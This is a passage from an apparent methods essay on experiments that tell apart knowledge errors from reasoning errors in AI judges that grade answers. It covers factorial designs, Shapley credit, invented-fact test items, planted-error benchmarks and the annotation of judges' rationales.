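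Recall may matter less in grading because the judge sees a candidate answer. When the judge compares two answers and only one is right, it may recognise the right one, as models did in WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions. But a judge that sees only a wrong answer has to recall the right one or notice that something is wrong.

*The Future of Facts* comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked models for facts, such as the scores of past basketball games, and also had them judge whether proposed answers were right. On games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, so about 84% of its verdicts would be right on an equal mix of the two. Yet a closed-book probe would suggest that it lacked half of these facts.

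More reasoning effort didn't noticeably improve the models' answers or their overall accuracy as judges. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and Google's models less biased towards accepting. An experimenter who retested an OpenAI model only on right answers it had rejected could therefore think it had recalled more facts when it had only become more lenient.

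Unlike a question-answering model, a judge may use the extra thinking tokens to compare a candidate answer with the criteria or check the answer's arithmetic. In studies of judges, the small gains from thinking on knowledge questions could therefore come from recall, reasoning or both.

### Using the two controls with a judge

An experimenter could adapt the filler and extracted-fact tests to find out why thinking corrects a verdict. The invented percentages below show how often a judge might correctly reject the two wrong lease answers, depending on what comes before its verdict.

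| Text before the verdict | Balance-sheet answer | Twelve-month answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 |
| Filler as long as the judge's usual reasoning | 24 | 30 |
| Facts from its reasoning about an unrelated question | 18 | 17 |
| Facts from its reasoning about the lease | 68 | 20 |
| Its full reasoning | 75 | 90 |

For the balance-sheet answer, the judge is right 50 percentage points more often with the facts about the lease than with the unrelated facts. Full reasoning adds only another 7 points, so recalling the rule probably accounts for most of the benefit of thinking. For the twelve-month answer, the lease facts make almost no difference, so the judge apparently needs to work through the dates. The gains from filler could come from either recall or calculation.

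The judge's reasoning will contain more than facts. A remark that the candidate counted too many months, for example, would reveal the verdict. To avoid this, the experimenter can have the judge answer the question before it sees any candidate answer, and extract the facts from that reasoning. The experimenter should also remove conclusions reached by reasoning about this question, such as "nine months fall in the year" and "the expense is $7,875", but can keep the rule about low-value items.

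The lists should come from all runs, including those in which the judge got the question wrong. Otherwise, the experimenter would select facts already known to lead to the right answer. Someone should also check the facts, since a judge may recall a false rule.

The placebo facts also need to resemble the real ones in style. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the reasoning behind the answers they were grading. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, and strong judges sometimes did too. A judge might similarly respond to a well-written list of facts without using its content.

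Some commercial models don't let outside researchers replace their hidden reasoning. With these models, the experimenter can instead switch thinking off and put the filler or facts in the prompt. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped only when it came between the question and the model's answer, so in a grading prompt the filler should follow the candidate answer.

If the lease rule never appears in the judge's reasoning over many runs, the experimenter can use Calderon and colleagues' method to test whether the judge has encoded it. With thinking off, the judge would read the leasing standard up to the exemption and try to complete the next sentence. If it succeeds, it has probably encoded the rule but cannot recall it, even with thinking. A larger thinking budget may not help then, but putting the rule in the prompt might.

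## Varying facts and thinking together

In a two-by-two design, the judge grades every item under four conditions: with no aid, with facts only, with more thinking only, and with both. The experimenter can then estimate all four probabilities *p*(*f*, *t*) defined earlier, including *p*(1, 1), and learn whether the two aids correct the same errors and whether some errors need both. Trials that supply only facts or only more thinking show just what each aid does alone.

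AI judges suit this design better than people do because a model can start every run from the same state, so one judge can grade the same answer under all four conditions. A person who has read the lease rule can't grade the answer again as if they hadn't, so experimenters often put different people in different conditions and compare averages.

### One hundred errors with two explanations

Suppose a judge makes 100 stable errors, meaning that without help it gets these items wrong on nearly every run. Facts alone correct 45 of them, thinking alone corrects 35, and both together correct 80. Because 45 + 35 = 80, the natural reading is that the judge made 45 knowledge errors, 35 deliberation errors and 20 errors of some other kind. A different mix produces the same totals:

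| What corrects the error | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts but not thinking | 45 | 30 |
| Thinking but not facts | 35 | 20 |
| Either one | 0 | 15 |
| Only both together | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |

Under the second explanation, facts alone correct 30 + 15 = 45 errors, thinking alone corrects 20 + 15 = 35, and both together correct 30 + 20 + 15 + 15 = 80. The 15 errors that either aid can correct count towards both the 45 and the 35 but only once towards the 80, and the 15 that need both aids make up the difference. The same three totals are possible with any number of errors from 0 to 35 in each of these two groups, as long as the groups are the same size.

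The two explanations have different consequences for a team that runs one judge with facts and another with extra thinking, and has a person settle every disagreement. Both judges are wrong on 20 of the 100 items under the first explanation and on 35 under the second, including the 15 that a single judge with both aids would get right. The team can find out which explanation is true only from the item-level results, which show whether each condition corrected each error.

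### Interaction and shared credit

Two aids interact if the effect of one depends on whether the judge also has the other:

interaction = *p*(1, 1) − *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 1) + *p*(0, 0)

For a stable error that either aid corrects, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because adding the second aid corrects nothing more. For an error that needs both aids, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The second explanation has 15 errors of each kind, so its average interaction is zero. The first explanation's average is also zero, but its interaction is zero on every item.

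When the aids interact, the credit each one gets also depends on which the experimenter adds first. The aid added first gets credit for every error that either would correct, and the second gets credit for every error that needs both. Suppose that, of 100 errors, 30 can be corrected only by facts, 20 only by thinking, 25 by either, 5 only by both together, and 20 not at all. If facts come first, they correct 55 errors and thinking then corrects 25 more. If thinking comes first, it corrects 45 and facts then correct 35 more.

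A common solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to credit language models that work in teams, describes it as the amount each member adds on joining, averaged over every possible order. For two aids, this gives

credit to facts = ½[*p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0)] + ½[*p*(1, 1) − *p*(0, 1)]

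and the credit to thinking follows by swapping the two aids. In the last example, facts get (55 + 35)/2 = 45 and thinking gets (25 + 45)/2 = 35. Those are also the Shapley values under both explanations of the original 100 errors, so three different mixes of causes now have the same credits.

Calculating the Shapley value separately for each item wouldn't distinguish errors that either aid alone corrects from errors that need both, because facts and thinking each get half the credit in both cases. Experimenters should therefore count the errors in each group, or report the interaction for each item.

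Shapley values also depend on which factors the experimenter includes. When Kumar and colleagues analysed three factors in the trial on 166 answers described earlier, the source received credit for the entire 32-percentage-point gain in the share of errors found. They had also varied a fourth factor, replacing the language model with a smaller program that checks whether claims follow from a text. When they included that factor, the source's credit fell to 10.5 points and the program received 18.1. This was partly because, without a source, the program called every claim unsupported, so it caught every error but also raised more than nine false alarms per error-free answer.

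### How many runs and how many errors

Chance can make errors seem to fall into groups that don't exist. Suppose the first explanation is true, and each run gives the item's usual result 90% of the time. With one run in each of the three conditions that include an aid, about 8 of the 100 errors would seem to need both aids and 6 or 7 would seem to respond to either. If the experimenter took the majority of five runs instead, each group would average fewer than one error.

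*llmSHAP* (2025), a study of applying Shapley values to language models, describes the same trade-off. Storing and reusing one result for each combination of factors is fast and guarantees the formal properties of the Shapley value, but it makes the model look more predictable than it is. Repeated sampling instead estimates the model's average behaviour.

The experimenter also needs a large sample of errors. If the second explanation is true of a judge's errors in general, a sample of 100 errors gives an average interaction of zero, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,300 stable errors. A judge that is consistently wrong on a tenth of items would have to grade about 13,000 items to produce them.

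### A crossing of references and thinking

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, ran all four conditions, using a reference answer as one of the aids. The AI judge, Qwen3.8-27B, checked the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools, such as the ID of a car to rent. The test set had about 1,600 right values and 1,000 wrong ones. Ma et al. scored the judge by AUROC, the percentage chance that it rates a randomly chosen right value above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

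| | No reference | Reference | Gain from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 85.45 | 96.01 | +10.56 |
| Thinking on | 90.27 | 94.74 | +4.47 |
| Gain from thinking | +4.82 | −1.26 | |

All four differences were statistically significant. The average interaction was −6.1 points, and the Shapley values were about 7.5 for the reference and 1.8 for thinking. Thinking would show a gain of 4.8 points if the experimenter added it before the reference, but a small loss if the experimenter added it after.

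Ma and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the reference and not from more reasoning by the judge. But the reference also came from reasoning, since the same model wrote it with thinking on. The model used the same record of the agent's earlier steps that the judge saw in all four conditions, so the reference added no outside facts. The main difference was that the model did its thinking before it saw the proposed value. Thinking first also helped the judges in Lin and colleagues' experiment, which were given their own earlier answers.

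The small loss from thinking may arise partly because the researchers used the judge's probability of answering "Yes" as its score. After reasoning to a conclusion, a judge may put nearly all its probability on one word, so its scores differ less and are less useful for ranking the values.

Other trials in the same paper test the effects of a fact and a conclusion separately, but with thinking off. In 142 cases, the right value was a default setting that the tool's description already stated. Restating the default changed the judges' acceptance rate for these values by at most 6 percentage points, while a reference explaining that the default applied raised it to between 73% and 88%. The judges already had the fact but didn't reliably work out that it applied.

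In another trial, the researchers restored to the agent's history a missing step that contained the source of the right value. As a placebo, they restored a different step of the same kind. Compared with the placebo, restoring the true source raised the average score of right values by 6 to 14 points, while scores for wrong values in the same cases moved by at most 3.5 points, so the judges in this trial did lack information. Running both versions with thinking on as well would have tested how a missing fact and thinking combine.

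Other studies of judges leave out one of the four conditions. Jayarao and colleagues tested a reference and thinking separately but not together. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared judge prompts on 48 tasks. A plain prompt and one with a reference both did better than one with a reference and an instruction to reason step by step. *L2-Bench* didn't test the instruction without a reference, so the result doesn't show whether step-by-step reasoning hurt in general or only alongside a reference.

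### Accuracy ceilings

Even if Jayarao and colleagues had tested both aids together, the result would have been hard to interpret on their reasoning questions. The 4B judge scored 77.1% without help, gaining 8.6 percentage points with the reference and 19.0 with thinking. If the two gains added up, it would score 104.7% with both. Since it can't score more than 100%, the interaction would be −4.7 points or lower.

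A question-answering study that tested every combination of thinking setting and text condition shows how much a ceiling can matter. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, 6,828 multiple-choice science questions with thinking on and off. Another model had written helpful, irrelevant and misleading texts of similar length for each question. The table gives the percentage of right answers with no text and with one helpful, irrelevant or misleading text.

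| Added text | Qwen3, off | Qwen3, on | Hunyuan, off | Hunyuan, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Helpful | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| Irrelevant | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| Misleading | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |

The helpful text raised Hunyuan's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with thinking off and 6.2 with it on, an interaction of −5.3. But Hunyuan already made far fewer errors with thinking on. The text removed 39% of the errors with thinking off and 37% with it on, so the interaction almost disappears when measured as a share of errors. Experimenters should report both measures. The interaction in Ma and colleagues' main result would remain under either measure, because thinking helped without the reference and hurt with it.

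The irrelevant text raised Hunyuan's accuracy by about 3 points with thinking off and slightly lowered it with thinking on. Using this text as the baseline instead of "no text" shrinks Hunyuan's interaction from −5.3 to −1.6 points, so most of the apparent interaction came from adding any text at all.

The table uses the first helpful text, and some of that text's benefit may also have come from pointing to the right option. In the researchers' published example, the first helpful text defines the right option and the second defines the wrong one. The second text, though also meant to help, raised Hunyuan's accuracy by only 1.3 points with thinking off and lowered Qwen3's by 0.5.

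A changed starting point can be a problem even when accuracy isn't near its maximum. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 34 fictional cases. The outcomes recorded for similar past cases shifted its approval rate by 55.1 percentage points with thinking off and 37.5 with it on. The difference of 17.6 points had a wide 95% interval, from 5.9 to 28.1. But turning on thinking also lowered the approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0% when the model had no past cases. The paper notes that this change in baseline could explain part of the 17.6-point difference.

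### Aids that cause errors

More thinking or more information can turn right answers into wrong ones. On the science questions without added text, thinking corrected 20.5% of Hunyuan's answers and turned 7.5% from right to wrong. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, thinking corrected the judge's verdict on 22.5% of the hard chat comparisons and turned it from right to wrong on 4.0%.

This means the five groups in the example of 100 errors leave out three patterns. Facts alone might correct an error that returns when the judge also thinks for longer, thinking alone might correct one that returns when the judge also receives the facts, or each aid might work alone while the combination fails. A full analysis has eight possible patterns for each error, and the experimenter also needs items that the judge originally got right.

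*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an AI agent, including tools, reasoning and planning. On HotpotQA, the Shapley values were 17.7 percentage points for tools, 2.8 for reasoning and −2.9 for planning. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent got 43% right with the best combination of three components and 24% with all five.

Retrieved information has also lowered accuracy in medical studies. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* found that connecting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to a collection of 18 medical textbooks reduced its accuracy by 4.36%. Two other reasoning models showed no significant improvement. These results show only how added information affects models that already reason.

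Two other medical studies come close to testing every combination of added facts and added thinking. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models with no help, with ordinary retrieval, and with retrieval plus multi-step reasoning. The combination improved accuracy, but the study did not test the reasoning alone. The combined system could also retrieve different passages, so a gain over ordinary retrieval might come from better information.

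*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* (Nguyen, Ruan and Chen, 2026) varied both context and reasoning, but compared reasoning across different models. Qwen3-32B, which reasons, scored up to 96% when it received the exam book's explanation of the right answer, and 89% when a search had to find that explanation among others. The larger Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model, scored 84%. The two models were trained differently, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone. The explanation contains the conclusion as well as the facts.

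### Unequal doses

In the example of 100 errors, supplying facts corrected more errors than extra thinking did, but missing knowledge wasn't necessarily the more common cause. With a larger budget, thinking might have corrected 50 errors instead of 35. A rule can't be converted into an equivalent number of tokens, so the experimenter should vary both the number of facts supplied and the amount of thinking allowed.

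How much a model thinks can also change with the facts it is given. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, models with thinking on wrote their shortest responses when given helpful text and much longer ones when the text was misleading.

An experiment that gives a judge facts can also give it a better procedure. Fox and colleagues attribute only about a third of the improvement from their fact-by-fact check of clinical notes to the list of facts, and the rest to the separate verdict on each one. If only the condition with facts had included separate verdicts, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the facts.

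### A feasible experiment with a judge

No published study appears to have tested an AI judge with and without a bare fact, and with and without thinking, in all four combinations. The science questions from *Thinking in a Crowd* would make such an experiment practical because each comes with a lecture, which is a human-written passage of background knowledge. The lectures are safer than the short texts because nobody wrote them with a particular candidate answer in mind, although some may still reveal the answer.

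The experimenter would first make two items from each question, one with the right option as the candidate answer and one with a wrong option. The judge would grade all 13,656 items five times without help. The experimenter would keep every item the judge got wrong all five times, along with 500 it got right all five times. If the judge got a tenth of the items wrong every time, this would leave about 1,400 errors.

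The judge would then grade these items in fresh runs, five for each of nine conditions. The conditions combine three kinds of added text with three kinds of thinking:

| Added text | Thinking |
|---|---|
| None | Off |
| A lecture of similar length on an unrelated topic | Off, with meaningless filler as long as the judge's usual reasoning |
| The question's own lecture | On |

The main two-by-two comparison uses the unrelated lecture and the question's own lecture, each with thinking off and on. The other five conditions show how much any added text or extra computation contributes. Badshah and colleagues used similar controls for web search. In one, the judge reconsidered its first verdict without new evidence, and in another, it received the search prompt with no results in it. Reconsidering without new evidence barely increased the share of answers the judge could rule on within the permitted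 error rate, so the improvement from web search came from the results themselves.

The nine conditions would require about 85,500 runs, a third of them with thinking on. With thinking on and given a shortened history, Ma and colleagues' judge took 2 to 7.5 seconds per verdict on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). At that speed, the runs with thinking would take 16 to 59 hours.

For each item, the experimenter would take the majority verdict in each condition, then count how many errors show each pattern of verdicts across the conditions. If no condition corrects an error, checking whether the judge used the lecture would help explain why. If either the lecture or thinking alone corrects it, the judge may have recalled the fact in the lecture while thinking, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Recall is the likely explanation if that fact appears in the judge's reasoning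 when the lecture is absent.

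## Test items built with a known source of difficulty

The experiments described so far start with a wrong verdict and look for its cause. An experimenter can also build items whose source of difficulty is known in advance. One item might depend on a fact the judge can't have learned, while another might require a long calculation but include every fact needed for it in the prompt.

### Controlling facts and steps

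The surest way to ensure that a judge doesn't know a fact is to invent it. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) did this for models that answer questions in *SynthWorlds*. They used a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, to produce two matching sets of about 6,300 documents. One set used real names, while in the other the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The 1,200 questions about each set therefore required the same reasoning.

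Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names and almost 0 on the invented ones. When the researchers put the needed documents in the prompt, the models did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones, so the invented names don't seem to have made the reasoning harder. But when the models had to search for the documents, they did worse on the invented names, mainly because the search worked less well. An experimenter who wants to supply a fact should put it directly in the prompt.

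Gu and colleagues made some questions harder by chaining up to four facts instead of two. Each extra step also required another fact, so when no documents were provided, the longer questions took more knowledge as well as more reasoning. To increase only the reasoning required, an experimenter has to add steps that reuse the same facts.

Test writers can also draw on private documents, such as a company's unpublished accounting manual, for facts that a judge lacks. Little-known published material is riskier, because Calderon and colleagues found that a model may have encoded even obscure facts.

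### A matched pair of lease questions

Changing the names in the lease example wouldn't hide the accounting rule, so the experimenter has to invent one. For example, the fictional country of Norvia might require companies to charge two thirds of the payments for a telephone lease evenly over the first half of the lease, and the rest evenly over the second half. A two-year lease costing $21,000 would then produce an expense of $14,000 in its first year and $7,000 in its second.

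| Item | Rule in the prompt | Lease starts | Expense asked for | Right answer | Wrong candidate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | 1 January | First calendar year | $14,000 | $10,500 |
| Missing fact | No | 1 January | First calendar year | $14,000 | $10,500 |
| More steps | Yes | 1 April | Second calendar year | $8,750 | $12,250 |

The missing-fact and more-steps items form the matched pair. In the more-steps item, three months of the second calendar year fall in the first half of the lease and nine in the second half, so that year's expense is $14,000 × 3/12 + $7,000 × 9/12 = $8,750. The wrong answer swaps the three and nine months.

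If a judge reliably grades the control correctly but gets the missing-fact item wrong, it has made a knowledge error, because the rule is the only difference between the two items. If it gets the more-steps item wrong, it had the rule but didn't apply it correctly. The experimenter still has to raise the thinking budget to confirm a deliberation error, because the judge may be unable to do the calculation no matter how long it thinks.

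The judge should also grade the right answers, because a judge that rejects any answer about an unfamiliar country would reject the wrong answer of $10,500 even if it hadn't learned the rule.

### Planting errors in candidate answers

Existing benchmarks for judges more often control the error in the candidate answer than the knowledge or reasoning needed to detect it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions on medicine, law, science, logic, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded most of the right answers into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each answer with one of four types of error:

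- a fabricated fact, such as an invented statistic
- a reversed logical relationship, such as swapping cause and effect
- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one
- an omission of an essential condition, such as a circumstance in which a drug is unsafe

The researchers made 523 pairs of each type, plus a more formal version of each pair and a version in which the flawed answer was about twice as long. Seven judges evaluated every version in both orders, picking the better answer and writing a rationale of two to four sentences.

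The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the judges. The last two columns come from a harder set of 139 pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one.

| Judge | Fabricated fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Fabricated fact, hard | Omission, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 81 | 37 |
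| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 67 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 | 42 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 | 27 | 52 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge at spotting fabricated facts but the worst at spotting omissions in the main set. On the hard omissions, most judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. There were only 30 hard omission pairs, and some of the verdicts may be debatable because the supposedly better answer also contained a flaw.

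These categories describe what is wrong with the answer, not why the judge missed it, so they don't separate missing knowledge from too little thinking. A judge may accept an invented statistic because it lacks the real figure or because it didn't check. It may miss a reversed cause and effect in a medical answer because it lacks knowledge of how the disease works.

The researchers also checked whether judges gave the right verdict for the right reason. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the question, both answers, the type of planted error and the judge's rationale. Sonnet accepted only rationales that pointed out the planted error, and rejected those that named a different error or just said that one answer was more accurate. It accepted 89% of 700 rationales for right verdicts.

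A human annotator agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 110 of 120 rationales (kappa 0.83). In the other ten, Claude rejected a rationale that the human accepted, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 89%. But the human could see Claude's decisions, which may have inflated the agreement.

### Errors marked by experts

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, with the errors annotated. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Some errors are natural, such as those in the main medical dataset, for which doctors reviewed GPT-4's ordinary answers to exam questions and spent a median of 29 minutes on each. For the main science dataset, GPT-4 drafted deliberately misleading solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors harder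 to spot.

The researchers asked models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that each of four models rejected, and then the percentage for which it named the error the experts marked. The theorem questions come mainly from mathematics, physics and engineering.

| Judge | Medicine | Science | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
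| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 / 5 | 68 / 31 | 85 / 48 |
| GPT-4o | 48 / 30 | 75 / 41 | 82 / 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 / 54 | 92 / 65 | 95 / 64 |
| o3-mini | 78 / 66 | 96 / 62 | 99 / 75 |

The models often rejected a flawed solution without naming the marked error, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that a judge found the mistake. But experts don't always agree on what the mistake is. One doctor who did the same medical task named the marked error in only 34% of cases.

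Lojban was the only subject in which every model did much worse than the experts. A Lojban expert correctly classified 92% of sentences in arguments about grammar as sound or flawed, while the models classified 68% to 84% correctly. In surgery, the best model matched the doctors at 91%. Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for the gap in Lojban, because models are trained on little Lojban text. But checking whether a sentence is grammatical also takes several steps, so the experimenter would need to put the relevant grammar rules in the prompt to tell whether the models lacked knowledge or did too little thinking.

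### Is subject area a fair stand-in for cause?

Researchers often treat medical questions as tests of knowledge and mathematical ones as tests of reasoning, and there is some basis for this. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored small models' written reasoning on its factual accuracy and on how much each step helped predict the right answer. On four of five medical benchmarks, the accuracy of the models' answers correlated more strongly with the factual score. But on two of the five, it correlated above 0.9 with both scores.

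Medical questions also vary in how much reasoning they require. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a program to sort questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that 32.8% mainly required reasoning. One of the benchmarks, *MedXpertQA* (2025), labels about three quarters of its text questions as reasoning questions. An experimenter who treated all medical questions as tests of knowledge could therefore get opposite results from two medical benchmarks.

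Even individual questions are hard to sort into knowledge and reasoning. A medical expert agreed with MedXpertQA's labels on only 79% of a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%. In one question labelled as reasoning, a mechanic repairing a tractor has contracted pupils and is wheezing. Choosing a treatment requires working out the likely cause from these clues, but also knowing which poisons cause these symptoms and how to treat the patient. Mathematics has the same problem, because a proof may depend on a theorem the judge doesn't know. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a continuum between knowledge and reasoning because most tasks need both.

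*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* allows a direct comparison between subject labels and planted errors. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 60.7% on JudgeBench's "knowledge" questions, but GPT-4o led by 13 percentage points on planted factual errors. The researchers call subject-based measures "approximate" and don't average them with results on planted errors. A question's subject can help predict where a remedy will work on average, but it can't show why a judge made a particular error.

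### Checking other methods against known causes

Items with a known source of difficulty can also test the other designs. An experimenter could collect 100 errors that a judge made because it wasn't given an invented rule, and 100 that it made with every fact in the prompt but corrected with more thinking. The experimenter could then check how often a closed-book probe, an intervention or a human annotator identifies the right cause when the labels are hidden.

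Let *a* be the share of the knowledge errors that the method labels correctly, and *d* the share of the deliberation errors. If the method later labels a share *o* of the judge's ordinary errors as knowledge errors, the estimated true share is

*k* = (*o* + *d* − 1) / (*a* + *d* − 1)

Suppose *a* is 0.9, *d* is 0.7 and *o* is 0.6. Then *k* is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the method overstates the share of knowledge errors by 10 percentage points.

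This formula assumes that every error has exactly one of the two causes and that the method works equally well on constructed and ordinary errors. A similar assumption failed in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which applied a formula of the same form to judges' accuracy. The paper used the judges' error rates on the whole benchmark to correct figures for easier items, and 30 of the 35 corrected figures came out above 100%.

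*VERSE* (2026) reports this kind of test for diagnosing failures of AI agents, using 1,354 records of agents' work, each with one planted fault. The diagnosing model's list of possible faults included the right type 98.7% of the time, but its first choice was right only 62.0% of the time, and it found the exact step in 36.9% of cases. A method for diagnosing judges' errors might similarly be good at listing possible causes but poor at choosing between them.

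In the same paper, planted faults made only 35.7% of runs fail. A missing fact likewise may not be the reason a judge gets an item wrong, since the judge might prefer whichever answer comes first. The control item helps exclude such cases because the judge must grade it correctly under otherwise identical conditions.

Comparing two methods with each other is a weaker test. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 1,260 science questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This agreement between the methods doesn't establish the cause, because high effort may have helped the models recall facts, and a reviewer can't easily tell from a wrong answer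 whether the model had stored the fact it needed.

### Do artificial errors resemble natural ones?

A method that works on planted errors may fail on natural ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which plants errors in scientific papers, warns that its mix of errors may differ from the mix that occurs naturally.

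Planted errors can also differ in ways that are hard to see. In one test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the flawed answers for 200 of the pairs. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones, but the judges' scores fell by an average of 18 percentage points.

Planted errors may not have the same effects as natural ones, even when their content matches. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to correct their own mistakes using planted ones. The training failed, although the planted mistakes covered nearly all of the models' natural ones. This is indirect evidence about judges, because the experiment concerned training rather than judging.

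There is some evidence that planted errors don't look artificial. In *CORRECT* (2025), people tried to tell planted errors in AI agents' work from natural ones. They mistook 47.1% of the planted errors for natural ones and recognised only 42.3% of the natural ones, so they did no better than guessing. Judges may still find planted errors easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

Some comparisons between judges hold even when a different model writes the errors. When Claude replaced GPT-4o as the author of the flawed answers, the ranking of judges stayed the same for fabricated facts and nearly the same for reversed logic, but not for omissions. An experimenter can therefore use several models to write the errors and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. The next check is to give judges facts or extra thinking on a sample of natural errors, such as those in GPT-4's medical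 answers, and see whether the method's labels predict which remedy works.

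## Annotating the errors in judges' explanations

If a judge writes a rationale, an annotator can read it and mark where the judge went wrong. This doesn't require running the judge again, so it works even on old verdicts from models that are no longer available. It can also reveal mistakes that nobody planned to test for, such as a misread question. But the annotator has to infer the cause of the error from only what the judge wrote.

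### From a rationale to a label

A careful annotation has five steps:

1. Split the rationale into separate claims and inferences.
2. Check each claim against a reliable source, and check whether each inference follows from the claims before it.
3. Mark the first error that matters, meaning the earliest one without which the verdict would probably have been right.
4. Assign that error to a category.
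5. Have a second annotator do the same without seeing the first set of labels, and calculate how well the two agree.

Suppose a judge passes both wrong answers to the lease question and writes these two short, invented rationales:

| Answer passed | Statement in the rationale | Annotator's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-sheet (about $8,000) | "Companies must put every lease on the balance sheet." | False, because low-value items are exempt |
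| | "The candidate did this and calculated depreciation and interest correctly." | True |
| | "The answer is correct." | Depends on the false rule |
| Twelve-month ($10,500) | "The company may charge the payments for telephones evenly over the lease." | True |
| | "Payments of $21,000 over two years come to $10,500 a year." | True |
| | "The answer is correct." | Does not follow, because only nine months of the lease fall in the year |

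The annotator would probably label the balance-sheet error "missing knowledge" and the twelve-month error "faulty reasoning". Both labels are guesses about the cause. In the balance-sheet case, the judge may have written the false rule because it failed to recall the correct one, or only because the candidate answer used that treatment. In the twelve-month case, the judge may hold a false belief about first-year charges that it never wrote down.

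The twelve-month rationale also shows how easily an annotator can miss an omission. Every sentence in it except the verdict is true, so checking the claims one by one would find nothing wrong. The annotator should list what a full check requires, including the dates, before reading the rationale.

Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, had law students annotate four older models' explanations of Vietnamese laws. Two of the nine error categories were for omissions, one for a core element of the law and one for an exception to it. The students could identify these because they could compare the explanation with the law, but there is often no such text to compare with a judge's rationale.

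### Symptoms that look like causes

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, annotated the mistakes AI judges made when deciding whether AI agents had completed tasks on a phone. Human annotators supplied trusted verdicts on 931 attempts. The researchers tested two models as judges, each in five set-ups. For the attempts that at least four of the five set-ups got wrong, they read the judges' rationales, looked at the screenshots, and assigned each failure one of seven root causes.

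GPT-5 mini had 48 of these failures. The most common causes were relying too much on the last screenshot (12 cases) and not recognising an unfamiliar sign of success (9). Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78, mostly from overlooking a condition in the task (27 cases), such as that the car park had to be the nearest one, or accepting a partly finished task (27).

It is risky to infer from the labels alone that judges missed unfamiliar signs of success because they lacked knowledge, or overlooked conditions because they thought too little. The label for relying on the last screenshot, for example, covers errors that may have different causes. Two of the five set-ups showed the judge an image of only the last screen, so those judges may have missed earlier evidence because they never saw it. A judge that saw every screen may have ignored that evidence. The first error calls for more information, and the second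 perhaps for more thinking.

Two people independently classified 30 of the failures and agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.957. This shows that the categories are clear, but people can agree on how to classify a failure without knowing what caused it.

### Where knowledge ends and reasoning begins

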